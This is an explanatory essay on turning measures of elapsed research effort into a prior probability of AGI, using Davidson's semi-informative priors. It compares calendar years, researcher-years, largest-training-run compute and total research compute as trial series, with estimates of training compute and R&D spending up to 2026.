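# Choosing which compute series measures elapsed effort toward AGI

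## How a measure of effort becomes a probability of AGI

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary. Here it means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money than the human would cost. This definition comes from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report Tom Davidson wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The definition covers both a single general program and a collection of narrower programs that can together do these tasks.

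Unlike many forecasts of AGI, Davidson's starts without information about what today's systems can do, how fast they improve or what they still lack. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, which is usually treated as the start of AI research. Once a year, this person learns only how much effort went into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI yet. The probability they should give to AGI by some later year is a prior, meaning a starting estimate that other evidence should then move.

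Effort can mean years, researchers or computation ("compute"). The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single operation such as an addition or multiplication on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. In a training run, a developer uses a large body of data to adjust a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. By the figures Davidson used, training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost around $4.6 million. Numbers this large are easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

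To turn effort into a probability, the forecaster divides it into trials, each of which is one chance of producing AGI, and picks a start point, the level of effort from which to begin counting failures. Every trial since then has failed. The forecaster then needs a rule for estimating, from the number of failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds.

### Laplace's rule and its 50%

The oldest such rule is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which he illustrated with sunrises. Someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but the same every day, and that before the first observation all values between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. Updating on N sunrises gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for another one. By the same reasoning, an event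 that has failed to happen in N trials in a row has a 1/(N + 2) chance of happening on the next. If each calendar year is a trial and the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 count as failures, the chance of AGI is 1/66 in 2021 and about 20% by the end of 2036.

The rule gives implausibly high probabilities when N is zero. It starts at 1/2, so the researchers who gathered at Dartmouth should have put 50% on AGI within a year and 91% on AGI within ten. In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*, Davidson points out that the rule would also have put even odds on a nuclear war during 1950, when a second country had only just acquired the bomb, and on the collapse of the Gherkin, a London office tower, within a year of its opening. In each case, people had reason to give lower odds. The rule ignores the fact that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, so its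 estimates start too high and stay too high. The 20% for 2036 is also too high, though less so, since any correction to the initial 50% lowers it too.

The probability from Laplace's rule also depends on the length of the trials. With two-year trials the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83%, and with monthly trials it is 99%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives another quiet decade a probability of 2/3. The other uses ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. As the trials get shorter, the answer falls towards 1/2, and Sevilla and Erdil recommend using this limit. After a time T without an event, the chance of none in a further time t is then 1/(1 + t/T), whatever the unit of time. This removes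 the dependence on trial length, but the rule still gives high probabilities of AGI early on. They warn that the rule gives poor guidance where there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record of failure is still short, which was the position of AI research in its early decades.

### The working formula

Davidson kept Laplace's reasoning and replaced the 50%. In his version the forecaster chooses the first-trial probability, the chance that the very first trial succeeds, by looking at how long comparable projects have taken. For calendar years he settled on about 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1000 to 1/100. (How to choose it when effort means compute is a harder matter, for later.)

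Laplace's rule works as if we had already seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. Davidson calls these a virtual success and a virtual failure. The chance of success on the next trial is the share of successes among all trials, real and virtual, so Laplace's rule gives 1/2 for the first trial. Davidson keeps the one virtual success but raises the number of virtual failures to 299, which gives the first trial a 1 in 300 chance of success.

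The number of virtual successes controls how quickly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 trials fail. The chance of success on the next trial drops to 1/600 with a tenth of a virtual success, to 1/150 with one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson thought the drop to 1/600 was much too large, since 50 failures are no great surprise at odds of 1 in 100. He thought the drop with ten was too small, and preferred a number between a half and one. The choice within that range matters little when trials are calendar years, where his probability of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% with one virtual success and 3.6% with a half. Using one also reduces the algebra to a single fraction.

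Call the number of virtual failures M. Just before trial j, if all the earlier ones have failed, the tally holds one success and M + j − 1 failures, so trial j fails with probability (M + j − 1)/(M + j). The chance that the first n trials all fail is the product of these terms:

M/(M + 1) × (M + 1)/(M + 2) × … × (M + n − 1)/(M + n) = M/(M + n)

Every numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. Setting n equal to M gives exactly 1/2, so M is also the forecaster's median estimate, at the start point, of the effort AGI will take.

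Now suppose F trials have already failed and D more will take place by the target year. The chance of no AGI through all F + D trials is M/(M + F + D). The chance of getting as far as today without AGI was M/(M + F). Dividing the one by the other gives the chance that the next D trials fail too, (M + F)/(M + F + D). What is left over is the chance of AGI:

**P(AGI in the next D, given F of failure) = D/(M + F + D)**

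For a forecaster at the end of 2020 who counts calendar years from 1956, M is 299, F is 64 and D is 16. The formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, which is Davidson's figure. It also reproduces his figures for other inputs. In this table, D stays at 16 years, and the columns differ in how many years of failure the forecaster counts.

| First-trial probability | M | No failures counted (F = 0) | Start point 2000 (F = 20) | Start point 1956 (F = 64) |
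|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 94% | 43% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 14% | 12% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 | 5.1% | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

In the row for 1/300, sixty-four years of failure lower the estimate only from 5.1% to 4.2%, so on this model they are a weak argument that AGI must be far off. A forecaster can get a figure of 1% or 2% only from a large M, which means having thought AGI very hard before anyone tried. Failure mostly lowers the estimates of optimists, who start with a small M. With Laplace's M of 1, the estimate falls from 94% to 20%. A smaller M can't raise that 20% much, because at M = 0 the formula becomes D/(F + D), here 16/80. That is Sevilla and Erdil's rule, so their answer is roughly the highest a forecaster can get from a given record of failure.

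The length of a trial also no longer matters. If we count in months, M, F and D become 3,588, 768 and 192, but the fraction stays the same. Only the first-trial probability changes, to about 1 in 3,600. Laplace's answers changed with the unit because his M was always 1, which meant one year for one seismologist and one decade for the other.

### From years to compute

A trial in the derivation can be an increment of compute instead of a length of time, provided each increment has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop an AI system. Going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP therefore involves as many trials as going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, although the second increase takes ten thousand times as many operations.

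The alternative is to make every extra FLOP count equally, but this concentrates the probability in too narrow a range. If M is a fixed number of FLOP, the working formula gives a 91% chance that AGI needs more than a tenth of M and a 9% chance that it needs more than ten times M. A forecaster who accepts this is about 82% confident that the compute requirement is within a factor of ten of M, without using any evidence about AI. Proportional trials spread the probability over many OOMs, which suits someone who doesn't know the requirement.

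Davidson also gives an argument from economics, adapting Charles Jones's 1995 model of research-driven growth. Let A be the level of AI technology and C the compute series. Suppose that growth in C raises A, and that the existing level of A makes further progress easier or harder by a factor A^φ. As long as φ is below 1, A is proportional to C raised to a fixed power, 1/(1 − φ). If φ is one half, the power is 2, so each 1% rise in C raises A by 2.01%, whatever the starting level. If every 1% rise in A is equally likely to be the one that reaches AGI, then every 1% rise in C is equally likely too. The condition on φ has decent support: across the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly steady rate, which is hard to reconcile with a φ of 1 or more. The equal chance for each 1% rise in A is a judgement about how breakthroughs arrive,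 and I know of no data that would settle it.

One OOM contains about 231 increases of 1%. Since M, F and D all appear in the same fraction, the factor of 231 cancels, and the forecaster can count all three in OOMs. F is the base-10 logarithm of today's level divided by the level at the start point, and D is the base-10 logarithm of the target year's level divided by today's.

F and D are both ratios, so multiplying a series by a constant changes neither. Suppose that all the compute behind AI research were always five times the compute of the largest training run. The two series would differ at every date but give the same F and D and, with the same M, the same probability. If the multiple had instead risen from 2 at the start point to 20 today, the broader series would have grown by one more OOM, and F would be larger by one. The argument about which series to use is therefore about how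 much growth there has been since the start point and how much to expect by the target year.

M also belongs to the series. It is a number of OOMs of that series, and a forecaster who moves to another series can't simply carry it over. Take an invented case in which one series has grown by 10 OOMs since the start point and will grow by 2 more, with M at 10. The chance of AGI is 2/22, or 9%. A second series has grown twice as fast throughout, so F is 20 and D is 4. If M stays at 10 the chance is 4/34, about 12%. If M doubles along with the rest, on the ground that a series which moves twice as fast has twice as far to go, the answer returns to 9%. Rapid growth alone proves little. (The level of a series can still creep back in through M or the start point, if the forecaster sets either from an absolute quantity of compute such as an estimate for the human brain.)

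### What the choice of measure did to Davidson's estimate

Davidson ran his model with three kinds of trial, and the results differ a good deal. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research group that studies trends in AI, sets them side by side as probabilities of AGI by 2036:

| Trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
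| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 25% |

Davidson set M for researcher-years so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the long-run average for American research, would get the same probability as in the calendar-year model. He put the growth of AI research at about 11% a year, so each year counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years of trials. In those units M is still 299, F rises from 64 to about 159, and D rises from 16 to about 40. The working formula then gives 40/498, or 8%. The probability only doubles, although the future effort (D) is two and a half times as large, because the past effort that failed to produce AGI (F) has grown too.

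The 15% for compute is harder to interpret because it reflects other changes besides the change of series. It averages four models, each under two forecasts of what the largest training run of 2036 would cost. The $100 million forecast gave 11% on average and the $100 billion forecast gave 20%. The model closest in method to the researcher-year calculation gave about 10%, so moving from years to compute seems to have more than doubled Davidson's estimate. Most of the remaining five points came from the start point. Two of the four models begin counting failures only at about 10²¹ FLOP, a level that AI training had passed shortly before 2020, so they include almost no failures. Davidson later trimmed the 15% to 13% to allow for the possibility of fewer virtual successes. For his overall figure of 8%, he gave the three kinds of trial equal initial weight and reserved a tenth for the possibility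 that AGI can never be built.

One objection to the model is that it gives every trial the same chance of success, which can't be right for the first few, since nobody was going to build AGI in 1957. Davidson tested variants in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes early success very unlikely, while keeping the chance of AGI within the first hundred years the same. With a hundred such achievements, the calendar-year figure for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%, so in this test the simple model's figure was too low by less than a factor of two. This result assumes we don't know how many achievements remain. If we knew that several independent ones were still missing, the probability would be much lower.

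A more serious limitation is how much evidence the model leaves out. Davidson thought its near-term figures were too high in 2021, because the AI systems of the day were plainly not close to AGI. When he added the assumption that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his overall estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. The calendar-year formula still does not use this kind of evidence in December 2026. With 70 years of failure and ten years to go, it gives 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2%. The whole drop comes from counting six more years without AGI, regardless of how much AI progressed in them. Compute-based trials do reflect how much effort those years contained, but they also leave out what the effort produced.

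That leaves the question of which compute to count. The candidates are these:

- The largest training run is the most compute that anyone has used so far to train a single AI system.
- Total research compute is all the compute that goes into developing AI, including experiments, unreleased models, synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and final training runs, but not the compute that serves customers.
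- World computing capacity is the combined speed of all installed computers, or in a narrower version of all AI chips.

Davidson used the largest training run as a stand-in for the total compute used in AI research. He said he would ideally have counted the total, which is harder to measure and forecast.

Each series also needs a unit. Physical compute is the number of operations the machines perform. Effective compute multiplies that number by the gain in efficiency since a stated reference year, so a better algorithm counts as more hardware. Three series and two units make six possible measures of effort, each with its own F, D and M.

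## Counting effort by the largest training run

A forecaster who measures effort by the largest training run assumes that AI advances when somebody puts more compute into one system than anyone has before. The smaller models that companies and universities train add nothing to this series, and neither do the experiments that lead up to a big run. Davidson expressed the assumption as an equation:

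**dA/dt = δ × (dC/dt) × A^φ**

A is the level of AI technology and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. C is the most compute anyone has so far used to develop a single AI system, and dC/dt is the speed at which that record rises. The constant δ converts compute into progress. As before, existing technology makes the next step easier if φ is above 0 and harder if φ is below 0 (perhaps because the easy ideas have already been found). The Jones model that Davidson adapted has the number of researchers in place of dC/dt.

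Both sides are rates, so time drops out and leaves dA = δ × A^φ × dC. Dividing by A^φ and integrating gives A^(1−φ) = (1−φ) × δ × C, plus a constant that stops mattering once C is large. This is the power law from the previous section. Progress therefore depends on how far the record rises, not how long the rise takes, and it stops when the record stops rising. A second developer who only matches the record adds nothing, and researchers contribute only through the compute they use.

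Davidson called the idea that the largest training run drives progress an interesting hypothesis to consider, but did not commit to it. He would have preferred to use total research compute, and the largest run is a fair proxy for that only while its share of the total stays steady.

In an earlier draft he tried a series based on the price of compute, where each 1% fall in the cost of a FLOP was a trial. He dropped it because it leaves out how much developers spend. By his figures, the price of compute fell by 11 OOMs between 1956 and 2020, while spending on the largest run rose by another 6.7 OOMs, from an assumed $1 to $4.6 million. A price series would have missed more than a third of the growth in the largest run's compute. It would also have forecast future growth poorly, since he expected only 2 OOMs from cheaper compute by 2036 and between 1.3 and 4.3 from higher spending.

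### Building the series

To build the series, the forecaster lists AI systems by date, estimates the training compute of each, and keeps only those that used more than any earlier system. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg does this with Epoch AI's database of models from 2010 onwards and plots the base-10 logarithm, so one unit is one order of magnitude. The line is flat between records and never falls.

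F depends only on the height of this line at the start point and today, so an error in the estimate for the current record directly changes F, but an error for a model from 2015 has no effect.

The forecaster also has to decide which operations to count toward a system. Until a few years ago, nearly all of them came from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers now add a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to favor the behavior that scored well. Both stages adjust the same model, so both belong in its total. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly counts the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and the base model DeepSeek-V3 as one model, because the developer made R1 by training V3 further.

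Synthetic data is a harder case, but the largest-run series should leave out the compute used to generate it, because those operations don't adjust the new model and total research compute already includes them. The same reasoning applies to distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, its teacher. The teacher's own training run is already in the list, and adding its compute to the student's would create false records. If the teacher took 10²⁷ FLOP and the student 10²⁶, the student would count as 1.1 × 10²⁷, a new record worth about ten trials, although nobody had trained anything larger. However, if developers move work from training to generating data, a series that leaves out both will understate their effort.

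AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 to play Go, took around 3 × 10²³ FLOP by common estimates, roughly what GPT-3 took three years later. The record for the largest training run therefore hardly moved between 2017 and 2020 if game-playing programs count, but rose steeply if only language models do. It makes more sense to count game-playing programs, because Davidson's trial covers any AI system and his definition of AGI allows for a collection of narrow ones. The imagined person who has been isolated since 1956 also couldn't tell narrow systems from general ones. Counting these programs doesn't change F today, because a language model holds the record, but it does change growth rates estimated from the years around 2017.

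Proportional trials need a starting point above zero, because growing from zero would take an infinite number of 1% increases. Davidson started from the compute that $1 bought in 1956, assuming that nobody could have built AGI with so little. He estimated that amount from GPT-3, whose compute divided by its cost works out to 6.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar. Compute prices had fallen by 11 OOMs since 1956, so a dollar then bought about 6.5 × 10⁵ FLOP.

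The choice of one dollar is arbitrary, but starting from $10 or $100 would have raised Davidson's probabilities by only about one or two percentage points. The price history is also uncertain. In a footnote, Davidson put the fall in the cost of compute at 13.5 OOMs instead of 11, which would make the start point about 2,000 FLOP and F 2.5 OOMs larger.

### The record from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-3 was the largest training run when Davidson wrote. The largest run with a published estimate is now that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, which took just under 10²⁷ FLOP, more than 50 million times what OpenAI's first GPT model took in 2018. The estimate comes from *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia 2026), the Italian translation of a New York Times article. The previous record-holder was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed as the largest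 known run in September 2026. The table gives some of the records since 2020.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | OOMs above the start point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 17.7 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 19.5 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 20.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | just under 10²⁷ | 21.2 |

F is 21.2 OOMs in December 2026, or about 4,900 failed trials if each 1% increase in compute counts as one trial. The last six years account for 3.5 of those OOMs, a sixth of the effort since 1956. A forecaster who thinks AGI was out of reach below 10²¹ FLOP, as Davidson assumed in part of his compute analysis, would start counting there and get an F of 6 OOMs.

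The figure for GPT-6 Astra is plausible given the hardware. Nvidia's chief executive said the model was trained on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. If the run lasted 100 days, each chip would have performed about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. That is a little under half of its rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is reasonable for a run of this size.

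These estimates are still rough because developers seldom publish the number. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) mentions figures for xAI's largest run from around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. Only 44 of the 70 notable base models that Epoch AI counted for 2023 had an estimate. The largest models usually become public, but a developer may be holding back a bigger one. Even so, a tenfold error in the current record changes F by one OOM in 21. Such an error matters more for questions about a particular threshold. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, and GPT-6 Astra is so close to that threshold that the answer could depend on rounding.

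According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), or 0.7 OOMs a year. The record has grown more slowly, rising by a factor of about 3,300 between GPT-3 in mid-2020 and GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026, or 3.6× a year. One reason for the gap is that Epoch AI's trend draws on many models, while growth in the record depends on one model at each end, and GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. If the record had grown 5× a year from GPT-3, it would now be close to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A forecaster who takes F from the record and D from Epoch AI's trend mixes two different series.

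### A better model from a smaller run

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Each earlier GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. But OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, which it released that summer, than it had used for GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 was the better model.

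You's explanation begins with a shortage of chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. He estimated the run would have tied up about half the company's chips for three months, when OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments. Developers had also found that extra training of an existing model, especially training it to reason through problems step by step, gave comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. OpenAI could have waited another year for a much larger model, but it was under competitive pressure to release something sooner.

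This is hard to reconcile with Davidson's equation, in which A can't rise unless C does. GPT-5 advanced the technology without coming near the compute record, so it adds no trials. The series instead adds trials for Grok 4, which came out the same summer and set a record, even though Transformer reports that it was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both of them smaller.

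OpenAI's effort had in fact grown. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* says that total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A series that tracks only the largest run misses that increase. In the extreme case, if every developer put its extra compute into experiments and other work outside the largest run, and nobody broke the record for five years, D would be zero. The working formula would then give no chance of AGI in those five years, however much the developers had spent.

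The series also doesn't reflect how many developers are close to the record. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that around 30 notable models would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. F would be the same if only the largest of these models existed. Leaving out the others is correct on Davidson's hypothesis, since later runs of the same size explore nothing new. It is less convincing if the developers are trying different ideas.

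In the series' favor, the break did not last. Epoch AI correctly expected OpenAI to return to larger runs for GPT-6, because the extra training on top of existing models could not keep growing at its 2025 pace for much more than a year. Josh You had not expected a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, and GPT-6 Astra's total came close to that in 2026. A pause of about a year is barely visible against the 21 OOMs since 1956, but it matters more in a forecast for the next ten years, when the whole of D may be only a few OOMs.

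### The limit on training time

Developers can enlarge a training run by using more chips, using better chips or running it for longer. They are running out of room to lengthen runs. Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4× a year since 2020 across 38 language models, each among the five largest at its release. Longer runs had accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

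A training run can be too long because chips and algorithms improve while it is going on. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a deadline T years away, and the combined efficiency of chips and algorithms grows at a continuous rate g. If the developer waits w years before starting, the run lasts T − w years and does useful work in proportion to e^(gw) × (T − w). This is largest when the run lasts 1/g years, so a developer with more time than that does more useful work by waiting and starting with better chips and algorithms.

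Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about 3× a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.35× a year. Together that is 4.05× a year, so g is 1.4 and 1/g is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in these trends, Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at between 6 and 14 months and expects frontier runs to reach that limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms improved 6× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the limit would fall to less than six months.

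Once training runs stop getting longer, a growth trend of 5× a year falls to about 3.6× a year, unless developers use more chips per run by building data centres faster or spreading a run over several sites. Planned data centres are large enough for this. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027. At 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, that is about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 8.6 months, some forty times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. Microsoft would have to give the whole site over to one model for most of a year, the same trade-off that held OpenAI back in 2025.

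### Slow and fast forecasts to 2036

The compute in a training run is the cost of the cluster (the linked machines that run it), multiplied by the computing speed each dollar buys and by the length of the run. A forecast therefore needs the cost of a present-day cluster. The largest known AI data centre, built for Anthropic by Amazon at New Carlisle, cost about $35 billion according to Epoch AI and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about $50,000 per H100. The chips behind GPT-6 Astra match about 250,000 H100s, so they would cost about $12 billion at that rate, and perhaps $10 billion without the building and its power supply.

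For the future cost, I use the two outer scenarios in Epoch AI's projections of model counts, which Epoch AI meant as plausible extremes. Both forecasts below start from 10²⁷ FLOP and a $10 billion cluster at the end of 2026, and assume that a dollar buys 1.35× more computing speed each year.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $1 trillion |
| Growth in that cost from 2031 to 2036 | none | 30% a year |
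| OOMs from higher spending | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| OOMs from cheaper compute | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| D, in OOMs | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Largest training run by the end of 2036 | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP |

In the slow forecast, companies finish the clusters they are building, find the results disappointing and don't go much further. Something like this could happen after a few more releases like GPT-4.5, or if developers keep finding cheaper ways to improve their models than a bigger run. The forecast is cautious, since its $30 billion cluster costs less than the New Carlisle site has already cost, and the Fairwater site could do two-thirds of the forecast's 2036 run as early as 2028.

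In the fast forecast, investors come to believe that AI will soon automate much of the economy, and they fund clusters to match. Current plans already point in this direction. PC Gamer reports plans to bring 400,000 chips online after GPT-6 Astra, four times as many as that model used. But the forecast requires spending nearly $5 trillion on a single cluster by 2036, and Epoch AI expects power limits to slow investment growth after 2030 even in this scenario. Epoch AI's median scenario, with a $200 billion cluster in 2030 and growth of 20% a year afterwards, gives a D of 3.1.

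If the cluster behind GPT-6 Astra cost $5 billion instead of $10 billion, each forecast's D would be 0.3 higher. Neither forecast allows for longer runs, and extending a 100-day run to 8.6 months would add another 0.4. Davidson's high forecast for 2036, a $100 billion run, comes to about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is between these two forecasts. GPT-6 Astra has already passed his low forecast.

The largest training run can't realistically keep growing 5× a year for the whole decade. That would add 7 OOMs by the end of 2036. Cheaper compute would provide 1.3 of them, and the other 5.7 would have to come from higher spending. The cluster would cost around $5,000 trillion, dozens of times annual world output. Even the fast forecast has the largest run growing only 2.5× a year on average, compared with 3.6× since GPT-3, and the slow forecast has it growing 1.5×.

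## Counting effort by total research compute

Total research compute is the series Davidson preferred in principle. A forecaster who uses it counts failed experiments, unreleased models and batches of synthetic data as attempts at better AI, along with released models, because any of them might turn up the method that AGI needs. On this measure, OpenAI's extra research spending in 2025 added many attempts, even though GPT-5 set no compute record.

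The broader series changes Davidson's equation by replacing dC/dt, the growth of the record, with R, the compute that all AI research uses in a year:

**dA/dt = δ × R × A^φ**

This is the Jones model with compute in place of researchers. In its solution, as before, the level of technology is a power of all research compute to date. The series is therefore a running total, and a trial is a 1% increase in that total.

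Total research compute keeps rising even after yearly compute stops growing. While yearly compute triples every year, the total is always 1.5 times the latest year's figure (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 and so on), so the two grow at the same rate. If yearly compute then stayed flat for five years, the total would rise from 1.5 to 6.5 years' worth, an increase of 0.64 OOMs, while the largest run might not grow at all.

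### When the choice changes the answer

Total research compute is many times the compute used in the largest run. As long as that multiple stays the same, the two series give the same probability for a given M, so the choice between them matters only if the multiple changes.

Future changes in the multiple matter more than past ones. If the multiple doubled between the start point and today, F is 0.3 OOMs larger, which is just over 1% of the 21.2 for the largest run. If it doubles again by the target year, D is also 0.3 OOMs larger, but that is about a tenth of the 3.1 in the median forecast for 2036, and D is the numerator of the working formula.

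### The share that goes to final training runs

The multiple is easiest to see from the share of research compute that goes to final training runs, the ones that produce a released model. Companies rarely publish this share. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated it in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* for OpenAI and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

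| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For each company, Denain and Wu compared the research spending with the cost of the final training runs for models released about a quarter later, because companies pay most of a model's cost some months before its release. They estimated the cost of each run from its training compute and the chips' speed and rental price.

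OpenAI's $5 billion is an estimate. Epoch AI worked from documents that investors received in September 2024, which listed $3 billion for training and a $1 billion write-off for "research compute", whose cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion spent in 2024, and added this to the training figure because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates training from research. Had it assumed three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs 8%. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that share. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million.

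The two Chinese figures are also uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, for which Denain and Wu could only give a range of $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, but this is too low because the research total still includes experiments for those models. Z.ai's disclosure covers the computing it rented but not the hardware it owns, so its true share is probably below 12.3%.

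These are all shares of dollars, but the series must be in FLOP. A dollar of research buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run, because chips sit idle more often while researchers wait between experiments, debug code and restart failed jobs. If final runs used 30% of the chips' peak speed and everything else used 15%, OpenAI's 9.6% of dollars would be about 17.5% of FLOP, and the multiple would be closer to six than ten.

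Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to have higher shares, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. A more basic problem for the forecaster is that three shares from roughly the same period can't show a trend.

### From dollars to FLOP

Companies disclose research compute in dollars, when they disclose it at all, so the forecaster has to convert:

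**FLOP = (dollars ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation**

At $2 per chip-hour, OpenAI's $5 billion buys 2.5 billion chip-hours, or 9 × 10¹² chip-seconds. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 25% utilisation, meaning that a quarter of its peak speed goes to useful work, it performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁴. Multiplying this rate by the chip-seconds gives 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a hundred times the compute of GPT-4's training run.

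Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for ordinary training. Over those ranges, $5 billion buys the following amounts of compute.

| Price per chip-hour | 15% utilisation | 25% utilisation | 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 4.2 × 10²⁷ |
| $2.00 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |
| $3.00 | 0.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |

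The highest figure is 4.7 times the lowest, a spread of 0.67 OOMs, which is small compared with an F of more than 20. An error that stays the same from year to year also doesn't affect growth rates, so a price or utilisation that shifts over time is the greater danger.

Compute prices rose in 2026. Anthropic told investors that compute on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute on its multi-year deals (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company's compute bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of the year (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), and it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*). Some of that increase came from higher prices for the same operations. If the average price for 2026 were $3 and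 a forecaster used $2, the compute estimate for the year would be 0.18 OOMs too high.

Counting chips avoids the need for a price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's fleet in two ways, from the company's reported power use and from its cloud spending. The estimates nearly agree for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million H100-equivalents (a chip's speed as a multiple of one H100) from power and 1.64 million from spending. They differ more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. OpenAI's compute therefore grew 4.5× in 2025 by the power estimate and 3.2× by the spending estimate, a gap of 0.15 OOMs.

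The chip count also provides a check on the dollar conversion. A fleet that grew at a constant percentage rate from 384,000 to 1.74 million chips would average about 900,000 over the year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute in research and half in inference (running finished models). At 25% utilisation, half the fleet would perform 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. OpenAI's projected research spending of $9 billion converts to 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These figures are close, but both depend on the same guess about utilisation.

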